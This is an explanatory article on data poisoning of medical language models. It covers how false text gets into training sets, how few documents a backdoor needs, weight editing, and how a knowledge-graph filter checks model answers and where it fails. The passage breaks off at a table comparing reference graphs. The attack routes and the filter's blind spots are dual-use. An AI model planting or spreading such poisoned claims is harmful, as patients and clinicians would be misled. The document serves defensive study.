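# Knowledge-graph filtering of harmful answers from poisoned medical language models

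## Poisoned medical language models and the idea of checking their answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on billions or trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and it can then reproduce much of what that text contains, including a lot of medical information. Most of the text comes from the open web, and no one reads all of it before training. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means planting false or malicious text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model later repeats the falsehood or behaves as the attacker wants.

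A doctor or patient who asks a poisoned model about a drug may get the attacker's answer in fluent prose, with no sign that it is wrong. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) staged such an attack at New York University and proposed a defence that leaves the model unchanged. Software breaks each answer into simple factual claims and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them.

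### How planted text reaches a model

The New York team worked with The Pile, a public collection of text often used to train language models. In the supplement to their paper, they sort its sources by how easily an outsider could have inserted text. They class court opinions, parliamentary records and the biomedical papers in PubMed as stable because institutions vet them. They class Common Crawl (a free archive of raw web pages), GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable. PubMed supplies most of The Pile's mentions of medical concepts, but Common Crawl's share is still significant. The team classes Wikipedia as stable, but notes that a vandal who times an edit to a data dump could still get false text into the collection.

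Getting onto a web page does not guarantee getting into a training set, since developers throw away most of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment section. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped planted question-and-answer pairs into those comments offline, so that nothing false went onto the live web, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, a large open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of those, 5.5% got past the filters for form, language and quality. The product is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

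0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

For comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate overstates the attacker's access in one respect, because it counts every page with comments as open, although moderators or login rules would close some of them. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as another route because their content never appears in the text that crawlers extract.

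Planted text is hard to find once it enters the training data. Quality filters are designed to remove low-quality text, so they can miss well-written false claims. In the comment experiment, 5.5% of the planted text passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of natural comments. Graf and colleagues also tried automatic rewriting, in which a model paraphrases web text before training. It removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the false claims meaningfully intact. Training then turns the text into weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, and nobody can recover a sentence by inspecting them. A developer who discovers the problem may have to retrain the model from scratch.

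Smithsonian magazine recounts that in early 2024 a team including Osmanovic Thunström put out two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", a condition they had made up. The listed lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots went on to describe the condition as real. They may have found it through web search rather than training, so the case is better evidence about the effect of false web content than about poisoned weights.

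### The New York University attack

Alber and colleagues chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, The Pile contains over 14 million references to these topics, spread over about 4.5% of its documents. The team used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write false articles on some of the topics and kept the others as controls. Generating 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

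The team then trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size). One was trained only on clean text. In the other six, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The supplement's figures show that these are shares of all the training text, with an average of 5,242 or 10,484 corrupted tokens in each batch of 1,048,576, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on a topic. Training ran to 31.4 billion tokens, so a 1% model was trained on about 314 million false ones. If these came from one field's 50,000 articles, each article was used about ten times.

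The researchers tested the models by giving them short openings, such as a medical term followed by "risks" or "treatment", and reviewing hundreds of the continuations by hand. The poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics. According to TechSpot, they also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the team had not attacked, so a defence that checks only a list of likely targets could miss some of the harm.

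The more famous result comes from much smaller doses. The team planted falsehoods about vaccines and also trained models with 4 billion parameters, each on 104.7 billion tokens. The smallest share of poisoned tokens that significantly raised the rate of harmful responses was 0.001%. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, the journalist Victor Tangermann quotes the paper's description of this dose as one million tokens out of 100 billion, supplied by 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. According to the quoted sentence, harmful content rose by 4.8%, but it is unclear whether this is a relative rise or a difference in percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose, but without the clean model's error rate, it is impossible to tell how much of the 7% came from the poison.

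All of these were base models, which only continue text. The experiment does not cover the assistants that patients and doctors use, which go through further training.

### Why the usual tests miss it

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, the fixed question sets researchers use to compare models. The medical benchmarks were MedQA (1,273 test questions in the style of professional board exams), MedMCQA (4,183 questions from medical entrance exams), PubMedQA (500 questions about research abstracts) and two medical parts of the broad exam set MMLU (272 and 265 questions). The team shuffled the answer options so that a model's preference for certain positions would not distort the scores.

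The result is less surprising given that a general medical exam includes few questions on any one poisoned topic and requires the model to pick an option rather than write advice. Models this small may also score too close to chance for a modest drop to be visible.

Later work with tighter controls also found that a benchmark failed to reveal poisoning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a false statement about the spleen and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on true statements in the same positions. Their scores on 14,042 MMLU questions differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Both models scored about eight points below the original, so a tester without the truthful model for comparison would have wrongly attributed the drop to the false statement.

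Asking directly about the planted fact is a better test, but not a reliable one. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule uses a model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. They planted false capitals in a small model, which still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct checks. Yet the facts that passed these checks accounted for 26 of the 63 game boards on which the rule's choice moved from the true city to the planted one.

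Alber and colleagues also tried three ordinary ways to repair their vaccine models. They put an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine before each prompt, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts with the question, and further trained a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 sound medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. This evidence is weaker than it looks because base models are poor at following instructions or using supplied context, as they acknowledge in the supplement, and the retrieval test used only nine different abstracts.

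### False facts without poisoned data

In an earlier study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar result by editing a model's weights instead of its training data. Their method treats a layer of the network as a store of associations that maps the internal signal for a subject to a signal for what the model will write about it. They computed the signal that would make the false continuation most likely, then altered the layer so that the subject's signal mapped to it. The edit changed about 1.1% of the weights.

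After the researchers inserted the statement "Aspirin is used to treat cancer", the model wrote more often about genes, cells and chemotherapy. Across 1,025 false biomedical claims, the wrong completion became more likely and the right one less likely, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The model's ability to predict ordinary text did not change. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

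This attacker needs to alter a model file and get other people to download it, whereas a data poisoner only needs to publish false text. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the downloaded weights with that of the official release. This would expose an edited file but not data poisoning, which corrupts the official release itself. They also mention checking the generated text against a medical knowledge base, which could work however the falsehood got into the model.

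### How much poison a large model needs

The models in the New York experiment were tiny by commercial standards. The team extrapolated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, still costing less than $100, to poison a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens. This estimate assumes that the attack's effect depends on the share of poisoned text, so a training set twenty times as large would require twenty times as many poisoned articles.

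Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption and found it wrong for the attack they studied. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In this case the behaviour was writing gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made the backdoor work at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, less than a sixth of the lowest share in the vaccine experiment.

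If the same held for medical falsehoods, the 2,000 vaccine articles might also be enough to poison a far larger model, but there is good reason to doubt that the result transfers directly. A made-up trigger phrase has no competing uses in the training data, while a false claim about a vaccine has to outweigh every true sentence about it. Rare topics should therefore be easier to poison than common ones, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile. Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that scaling exponents depend on the regime, which is another reason not to apply one number across settings.

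The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of poisoning survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival, in pairs such as Pfizer and Moderna, at 0.001% to 0.1% of training tokens. The base models showed a clear bias. After instruction tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one of 709 million kept under 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a triggered behaviour in a model of 4 billion parameters. With 32 tries per prompt, the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time after the initial training and 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and the rate stayed at 20% or more after two further kinds of training. This result comes from a single run at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. None of these experiments shows how much poisoned text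 it would take to make today's largest assistants repeat medical falsehoods.

### Checking the answer instead

Output checks are appealing mainly because a hospital that buys a language model can inspect what the model writes, but cannot inspect its training data and usually cannot retrain it. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the New York team works, stresses that the team's method works with any model, that people can follow how it reaches a verdict, and that it runs easily on consumer hardware.

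The check also doesn't depend on where an error came from, because it only compares claims with a reference. It treats a planted lie about a vaccine the same way as an honest mistake about a dose. This is useful because much bad medical text wasn't planted by an attacker. Such text is common on the web, and TechSpot notes that even PubMed holds papers on treatments that better evidence has since displaced.

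The reference here is a knowledge graph. Its nodes are concepts, such as drugs, diseases and procedures, and its edges are named relations between them. Each edge and the two concepts it connects form a triple, written as origin, relation and target, as in "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes". A program can look up a model's sentence in the graph once the sentence is written as a triple.

Judging such a filter takes a few standard measures. Suppose it screens 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

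| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Filter lets through | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are harmful before any filtering, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it lets through, 840 of 900, or 93.3%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 90 of 150, or 60%. It is this low because there are so many harmless answers that flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90), or 72%. It does not count the 840 harmless answers that the filter correctly let through.

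Of these measures, precision depends most on the base rate. If harmful answers become rarer while recall and specificity stay the same, precision falls. The 80.3% precision that Alber and colleagues report, alongside a recall of 91.9%, is therefore specific to the mix of passages they tested.

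## How the knowledge-graph filter works

The filter behind these figures works in three steps. A language model first turns an answer into triples. A smaller model then matches each part of a triple to the closest entry in the graph, which gives a candidate triple in the graph's vocabulary. Finally, a program searches the graph and accepts the claim only if it finds the candidate there. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* contains a full extraction prompt and the rules the team added to this basic design.

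### Turning an answer into triples

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract claims, prompting it to list the medical relations in a passage as comma-separated triples under a fixed heading. For example, "Metformin is usually the first drug for type 2 diabetes" might become "metformin, is first-line drug for, type 2 diabetes". The wording of a relation can differ from the graph's because the published prompt does not include the graph's list of relations.

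Most of the prompt's instructions limit what GPT-4 should extract. It should leave out generic terms such as "a medication", drop relations that are too vague, remove duplicates and take care with negations. It should include a relation only if the text states it or implies it with near certainty. It should return a few confident triples rather than a long list of doubtful ones. If it finds none, it should return only the heading.

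This makes sense for a lookup, since no graph has a useful entry for "a medication". But the filter never checks a claim that GPT-4 leaves out. "You can stop taking the tablets once you feel better" names no drug or disease, so it would probably yield no triple, however dangerous it is for a particular patient. If an answer consists entirely of such sentences, the program has nothing to look up, and the supplement contains no rule for that case.

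### The graph

The reference graph is the Biomedical Informatics Ontology System (BIOS), which machine-learning programs compiled from the research papers in PubMed (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, *BIOS*, 2022). The first release held 4.1 million concepts and 7.3 million triples, such as "acetaminophen, may treat, fever". A concept can have many names; for example, "type 2 diabetes", "T2DM" and "NIDDM" all belong on the same node. One name is the preferred term, usually the one that appears most often in PubMed.

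Alber and colleagues cut this down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. They say they discarded synonyms to simplify the graph and relied on the matching step to connect different names for the same thing. That can't fully explain the reduction. In the 2022 release, 89% of the concepts had only one name, so discarding the extra names would have left all 4.1 million concepts in place. They describe what they removed as "non-parent terms (synonyms)", which may mean that they also dropped narrower concepts under broader ones. They probably also started from a later release, since their relations include "contraindication" and "may diagnose", which are not among the 19 relations in the 2022 release.

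The resulting graph has about 0.5% as many concepts as the 2022 release, but around 19 triples per concept, compared with fewer than two in that release. If the remaining concepts are mostly common diseases and drugs, removing the others may do little harm to a filter for everyday clinical questions, but the supplement doesn't list them.

The team also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), in which the US National Institutes of Health links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. Yu and colleagues counted 21 million triples in UMLS, far more than in BIOS, but the New York team found too few of the relations they needed. For example, no path in UMLS leads from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. They did not test most other published biomedical graphs because these focus on genomics and other basic science.

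### Matching words to the graph

GPT-4's triples rarely use exactly the words in the graph, so the filter has to do entity linking, and it has to do the same for relations. It uses MedCPT, a model that turns a phrase into an embedding of 768 numbers. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, trained it on three years of PubMed search logs, from which they took 255 million pairs of a search query and an article that a user clicked. One network embeds the query *q* and another embeds the article *d*. The relevance score is the inner product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

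Rel(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Training adjusts the networks so that the clicked article outscores the other articles in the same batch. For query *i* and its clicked article, the main part of the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(E(qᵢ) · E(dᵢ)) / Σₘ exp(E(qᵢ) · E(dₘ)) ]

where the sum runs over every article in the batch. The loss shrinks as the clicked article's share of the total grows. A matching term does the same for articles and the queries that led to them, and pairs with more clicks count for more. After enough of this, a query lies close to the articles that people wanted, even if the two share no words.

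Embeddings let the filter match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma" if the graph has only the second name. The filter needs to embed the graph's entries only once. At four bytes per number, the embeddings for all 21,706 concepts take up about 67 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop can search them easily.

The weakness is that clicks measure relevance, and two terms can be relevant to each other without meaning the same thing. Jin and colleagues give the example of a search for the gene MAP3K3, which also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. Yu and colleagues found that two other embedding models were bad at telling 1 from 2 or α from β. Even their improved model rated "dinoproston" and "dinoprost", two different drugs, as similar enough to merge. Such an error wastes a few seconds of a search engine user's time, but it can lead the filter to check a claim about one drug against the facts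 about another.

### The added rules

The team added three rules to deal with faults in the matching, and kept two of them in the final version.

The negation rule addresses an early problem in which the embedding models tended to match a negative relation to its positive counterpart, so a denial and the claim it denied became the same candidate triple. Biomedical graphs almost never record what isn't the case. BIOS has "may treat" but no "does not treat", and the nearest thing to a negative is a relation such as "contraindication". The positive and negative phrases also share most of their words, and Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) point to evidence that current similarity methods may capture wording more than meaning. The filter now uses spaCy, a free text-analysis library, to look for a negation in the relation, and reverses the lookup result if it finds one.

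With this rule, a claim counts as true if exactly one of two conditions holds:

- the candidate triple is in the graph
- the relation in the original claim is negative

Under the exact-match rule, if the graph has an entry that matches a phrase exactly or within a small tolerance, the filter discards the looser matches. This implies that the filter otherwise considers several neighbours for each phrase, although the supplement doesn't give the number used in the main experiments. Considering more neighbours produces more candidate triples, which raises the chance that one of them happens to be in the graph and lets a false claim through. In the team's tests on single triples, the rule raised recall but lowered precision somewhat, as one would expect.

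The rule that the team left out concerns relations that should exclude each other. For example, the closest relation to the false claim that metformin is contraindicated in type 2 diabetes is "contraindication", but "may treat" could appear further down the ranking, and the graph presumably contains "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes". The filter could then accept the claim because of a triple that contradicts it. To prevent this, the team wrote a list of incompatible relations by hand. When two relations in the ranking conflict, the filter removes the lower one.

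The list covers 11 relations, which make 55 possible pairs. UMLS has 974 kinds of relation, or about 474,000 pairs, which helps explain why the team considered the approach impractical for larger graphs. Leaving out the list worsened each measure by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The exact-match rule probably has much of the same effect, because an exact match for "contraindication" already removes "may treat".

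### Four claims, worked through

The supplement's example is "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". This is true, since a hemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in the brain and aspirin makes blood slower to clot. The filter handles it as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes the triple "aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke".
2. MedCPT finds "aspirin" and "hemorrhagic stroke" in the graph and matches "does not treat" to "may treat".
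3. The program looks for "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph doesn't contain it, so the provisional result is false.
4. spaCy detects the "not", and the program reverses the result to true.

The table compares this with three other claims. The last two use UMLS as the reference because its lack of a link between appendicitis and appendectomy is documented.

| Claim | Reference graph | Candidate in graph? | Negative relation? | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
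|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke | BIOS | No | Yes | True | Yes |
| Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke | BIOS | No | No | False | Yes |
| Appendectomy treats appendicitis | UMLS | No | No | False | No |
| Appendectomy does not treat appendicitis | UMLS | No | Yes | True | No |

The dangerous claim that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke fails the filter because the graph contains no such triple. The match must be exact because related triples may well exist. Doctors give aspirin after many ischemic strokes, which blocked arteries cause, so the graph may link aspirin to "ischemic stroke" or just "stroke". If the filter accepted either term in place of "hemorrhagic stroke", the claim would pass.

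The appendicitis claims are more worrying. One missing triple makes the filter reject a true statement and accept its denial, and a patient who believes the denial might refuse an operation.

An attacker could easily use denials of this kind. In their prompt for generating poisoned neurosurgery articles, Alber and colleagues suggested claiming that a procedure doesn't work for a condition it normally treats. If BIOS has the triple for that treatment, the lookup succeeds, the negation turns the result to false, and the filter catches the denial. If BIOS lacks the triple, the denial passes. In the tests on single triples, the negation rule raised precision and slightly lowered recall. This is consistent with a few harmful denials getting through this way, though the averages can't confirm it.

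Phrases can also negate a claim without using "not". For example, "is ineffective against" and "fails to relieve" both deny a benefit. Whether the program reverses them depends on which words and constructions its detector covers.

### From triples to a whole passage

An answer usually contains several claims, so the filter must combine its verdicts on triples into a verdict on the passage. The supplement reports results at both levels but doesn't state the rule for combining them. The obvious rule is to flag a passage if any of its triples fails. The published recall figures, 81.3% for single triples and 91.9% for passages, are consistent with this rule, because a harmful passage often makes more than one false claim and the filter would need to catch only one. Other rules could produce the same pattern, so this is a guess.

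The rule matters a lot for long answers. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects one true triple in ten, and that these errors are independent (both assumptions are for illustration). An entirely correct answer with five triples would then get through an any-failure filter with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the filter would flag about 41% of such answers. With ten triples, it would flag about 65%. A majority rule would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would also pass an answer that gave four correct facts about a drug and one fatal piece of advice.

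Whichever rule applies, the software can show a reader the triple that failed, which is more useful than a bare warning. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (2025) lists this as an advantage of its system, FAITH, which scores a claim by the paths between its concepts in a graph instead of requiring one exact triple. In the New York filter, a clinician can see that the program looked for "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke" and didn't find it, but it is much harder to explain why MedCPT placed two phrases close together. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that MedCPT's similarity scores are not explainable.

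### Treating absence as falsehood

The filter follows a closed-world rule, which treats every claim absent from the graph as false. This works well for a complete reference, such as a railway timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run. An open-world rule treats a missing claim as unknown. This suits a medical graph better, because nobody has written down every true relation between every drug and every disease.

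The graph's 21,706 concepts form about 471 million ordered pairs, and its 416,302 triples can link at most about one in 1,100 of them. Most of the other pairs have no relation worth recording. But among pairs missing from the graph, the filter cannot distinguish those that medicine has ruled out from those that the graph's compilers missed.

Gaps in the graph are also hard to avoid as medicine changes. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes knowledge graphs as costly to curate and liable to lag behind clinical knowledge. The filter would therefore flag a correct statement about a newly approved use of an old drug until someone updated the graph.

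If a new drug has no entry in the graph, a search for the nearest concept still returns something, perhaps an older drug of the same class. The supplement mentions a tolerance for exact matches but no minimum similarity below which the program rejects a match. Without one, the filter would check a claim about the new drug as if it were about the older one, and the claim could pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with the new drug.

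UMLS was sparse, capturing only about 11% of the true relations in the team's tests, so the closed-world rule made the filter reject most correct claims. Recall was slightly higher than with BIOS, but recall can be misleading for this design because an empty graph would flag every positive claim and reach 100% recall on them.

There are still good reasons to treat a triple missing from the graph as false. Letting a harmful answer through is usually worse than sending a harmless one for review. A lookup also needs some way to call a claim false, and a graph with almost no negative triples provides little evidence other than a triple's absence. The team applied the same policy when they tested GPT-4 as an alternative judge of the triples, telling it to answer "false" if it was unsure or if the matter was still under debate. Yu and colleagues made a related assumption when they built BIOS. To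 train the program that extracts relations, they used pairs of concepts with no recorded relation in Wikidata, a general-purpose public graph, as negative examples.

An open-world version would need three verdicts: supported, contradicted and unknown. The program could check the graph for support as it does now. To mark a claim as contradicted, it would need a record of which relations exclude each other, which the discarded list provides. That list hardly matters under the closed-world rule, but it would become the main source of "false" verdicts on positive claims.

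The list would need work before an open-world filter could use it. It marks "may treat" and "may cause" as incompatible, but painkillers relieve headaches and can also cause them if taken too often. A filter that used the list as it stands would flag a correct warning about overuse as a contradiction. The filter would also produce many unknowns, and someone would have to decide whether patients should see them.

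### How independent the check is

Once the program has a candidate triple, the lookup gives the same result every time, however fluently the answer is worded. Language models carry out the earlier steps, so the results of those steps can vary and can depend on the answer's wording.

At this step, GPT-4 can omit a false claim, misread a negation, or add a relation that isn't in the passage. It can also replace a false claim with the correct fact, which may have appeared more often in its training data. That last error would be the hardest to notice, because the filter would then approve a claim that the answer doesn't make. The prompt requires explicit textual evidence, which should make these errors less common, but the program doesn't compare the triples with the original text.

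*SafePassage* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the risk that a language model "extracts" information that isn't in the document. It requires the model to also produce a supporting passage, which must be grounded in the document and consistent with the extracted information. A similar check between GPT-4 and the graph would catch invented or silently corrected triples, but not omitted claims, which leave no triple to check.

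Alber and colleagues also tested the lookup without GPT-4, using triples from the graph as true claims and shuffled triples absent from the graph as false ones. The lookup made almost no errors, which was close to guaranteed because the test defined truth as presence in the graph. The result still suggests that the lookup itself is sound, and that the filter's difficulties come from translating prose into the graph's terms and from gaps in the graph.

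Using GPT-4 to extract claims weakens the defence more for some models than for others. In the experiment, GPT-4 read the output of small models that the team had poisoned themselves, so the planted articles could not affect GPT-4. A hospital might instead use one model both to answer questions and to extract claims, to save money or to keep patient data on its own computers. A model that had learned a falsehood would then select which of its own claims were checked. Using two commercial models from different companies is safer, but they may well have been trained on many of the same web pages.

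The other parts of the filter are also related, because MedCPT and the programs that found the terms and relations in BIOS all started from PubMedBERT, an earlier model trained on PubMed abstracts. BIOS takes its facts from PubMed, which also supplies most of the medical mentions in The Pile. The filter is therefore most independent when the falsehood comes from outside the research literature, as in the New York attack. If PubMed itself contains the error, the model's version and the graph's may come from the same papers, and the lookup would confirm it.

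The matching and lookup steps could plausibly run easily on consumer hardware, as claimed, but the tested version used GPT-4 for the extraction step, which ran on OpenAI's servers. A hospital that copied this version would have to send every answer to an outside company before it could check it.

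## The experiment on poisoned models

Alber and colleagues tried the filter on text that their own poisoned models had written. They scored it on whole passages, and again on the single triples that GPT-4 had extracted:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 78.1% |
| Single triples | 81.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 72.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, on both harmful and harmless passages, that are correct. The filter caught about 11 in 12 harmful passages, but one in five of its flags was a false alarm, and more than one in five of its verdicts were wrong.

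Most accounts of the work repeat only the recall. The abstract of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives it together with the F1 score and leaves out precision and accuracy. A reader can still recover the precision P from the F1 score and the recall R:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

Other accounts are less exact. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) mentions a "claimed effectiveness of 91.9%". A reader could easily mistake this figure for the accuracy, which was almost 14 points lower.

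### The passages and who judged them

According to Hackaday, the test used 1,000 random passages. For a sample of that size, sampling error alone is about ±2 percentage points for recall and nearly ±3 for precision. The paper's supplement doesn't give the number of passages or the team's method of choosing them.

The "random" passages probably weren't a random draw from everything the models wrote. The published figures are consistent only if about 71% of the passages were harmful, whereas TechSpot reported that the most lightly poisoned vaccine model gave incorrect information in just over 7% of its answers. The smaller models in the main attack had 500 to 1,000 times as large a share of poison as that model, so they presumably did worse, but 71% would be high even for them. The team may have sampled from a pool of mostly harmful passages. Or the labels may cover ordinary mistakes, which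 a model with 1.3 billion parameters makes often, poisoned or not.

In the attack experiment, human medical experts reviewed 5,400 samples of text from the six corrupted models for harm, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a New Scientist report. The supplement mentions manual review of "hundreds of passages", so the two counts may refer to different parts of the work. It doesn't state who labelled the passages for the detection test or whether the labellers could see the filter's results.

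Medical experts would have judged whether a passage was harmful, while the filter checks whether its claims are false. If a passage contained a wrong but trivial fact, the experts might call it harmless, and the filter would be charged with a false alarm for correctly flagging it. A passage that was dangerous because of something it left out would count as a miss, even though the filter can only check what a passage states. Some of the errors in the table may come from this mismatch.

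Some of the falsehoods suited the filter well. In Kowatek's example, a poisoned model claims that metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug, can also treat asthma. That claim converts directly into a triple, and BIOS should have no matching entry. The other examples deny outright that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants work. These are harder for the filter to catch because the graph must contain the positive claim.

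The passages were probably short. In the attack experiment, the team set a minimum of 30 new tokens per prompt, which is only a sentence or two. The detection figures also suggest short passages. Suppose that the filter flags a passage whenever one of its triples fails, and that its misses are independent. It misses 18.7% of harmful triples, so a passage with *k* harmful triples would slip through with probability 0.187ᵏ. The filter missed 8.1% of harmful passages:

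0.187ᵏ = 0.081, so k ≈ 1.5

On these assumptions, a typical harmful passage contained only one or two harmful triples. A modern assistant's answer to a medical question can run to several hundred words and make dozens of claims. Each claim adds another chance of a false alarm, so the published precision may not hold for answers of that length.

About 70% of the triples were labeled harmful, almost the same share as for passages. If each triple had been judged separately, the share would probably have been lower, since even a dangerous passage usually includes some true statements. Most passages may have yielded only one triple, or each triple may have taken the label of the passage it came from. In the second case, every true statement that the filter let through from a harmful passage would count as a miss, and the filter's real recall on false triples would be higher than 81.3%.

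### What each rule contributed

The team tested the effect of the added rules by starting with a basic version of the filter and adding them one at a time. They report this test only for single triples. The last two columns of the table convert the percentages into counts for 1,000 triples, 700 of them harmful, which is roughly the share that the published figures imply.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Harmful triples caught | False alarms |
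|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | 79.7% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 522 | 133 |
| With negation detection | 82.4% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 518 | 111 |
| With exact matching as well | 79.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% | 568 | 146 |
| With the list of incompatible relations as well | 79.7% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 569 | 145 |

Negation detection was worth adding because, for every 1,000 triples, it removed about 22 false alarms and let through only four more harmful triples. It reduced false alarms by accepting true denials, which the basic filter rejects.

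Exact matching had a larger but less clear-cut effect. It caught 50 more harmful triples per 1,000 but added 35 false alarms, so about 59% of the extra flags were right. Flagging the same number of remaining triples at random would have been right about 49% of the time. The rule therefore made the filter slightly better at distinguishing harmful triples from harmless ones, but much of the rise in recall came from flagging more triples overall. Without the looser matches, both false and true claims are less likely to match a triple in the graph.

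Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed falsehood could injure a patient and a false alarm takes a clinician half a minute to dismiss, catching 50 more falsehoods is well worth 35 more false alarms. The tradeoff is less attractive if the alarms go straight to patients, who can't easily tell which ones to ignore.

The rules were added one after another, so the table doesn't show how exact matching would perform without negation detection, or how either rule affects whole passages.

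The team marks the third version, without the list of incompatible relations, as the one used in the main experiments. But the main results they report for triples, 81.3% recall and 79.7% precision, match the fourth version, which includes the list. The difference is a tenth of a percentage point, too small to matter except to someone trying to reproduce the result.

### Three embedding models

The team also tried three different models for matching phrases to the graph. All are 110-million-parameter versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into embeddings, but they were trained differently. BERT-base was trained on general English text by guessing hidden words. BioClinicalBERT builds on a biomedical version of BERT and was trained further by the same method on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. MedCPT, the model used in the final filter, was trained on PubMed search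 clicks.

| Model | Triple recall | Triple precision | Passage recall | Passage precision | Passage F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | 81.3% | 79.7% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| BioClinicalBERT | 86.0% | 74.0% | 92.8% | 74.3% | 82.5% |
| BERT-base | 85.7% | 72.9% | 92.8% | 73.6% | 82.1% |

MedCPT has the best F1 score and the lowest recall. Alber and colleagues suspect that the other two work more like fuzzy string matching, pairing phrases that look alike instead of phrases that mean the same thing.

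The closed-world rule helps explain why poor matching would raise recall. When the program matches a phrase to the wrong concept, the resulting triple is usually absent from the graph, so the filter marks the claim as false. In a test where most of the claims are harmful, that label will often be correct, even though the filter looked up the wrong concept. The filter will also mark many of the true claims as false, which lowers precision.

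On whole passages, the other models' advantage over MedCPT in recall shrinks to less than a percentage point, but their precision is still 6 to 7 points lower. In 1,000 passages with the same proportion of harmful ones as the test, MedCPT would miss about six more harmful passages than BioClinicalBERT and raise nearly 70 fewer false alarms.

Extra training on medical text seems to matter less than the kind of training. BioClinicalBERT beats the general model by only 0.4 points of F1 on passages, while MedCPT beats BioClinicalBERT by 3.2. That makes sense, since finding the right entry for a phrase is more like searching than guessing a hidden word. But these are only three models, and the team acknowledges that larger open models do better on standard embedding tests. They left choosing a better model to later work.

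### A graph with too few relations

Replacing BIOS with UMLS, the US collection of medical vocabularies, appears to make the filter more sensitive:

| Graph | Triple recall | Triple precision | Passage recall | Passage precision | Passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 81.3% | 79.7% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| UMLS | 91.9% | 55.1% | 94.5% | 72.1% | 69.9% |

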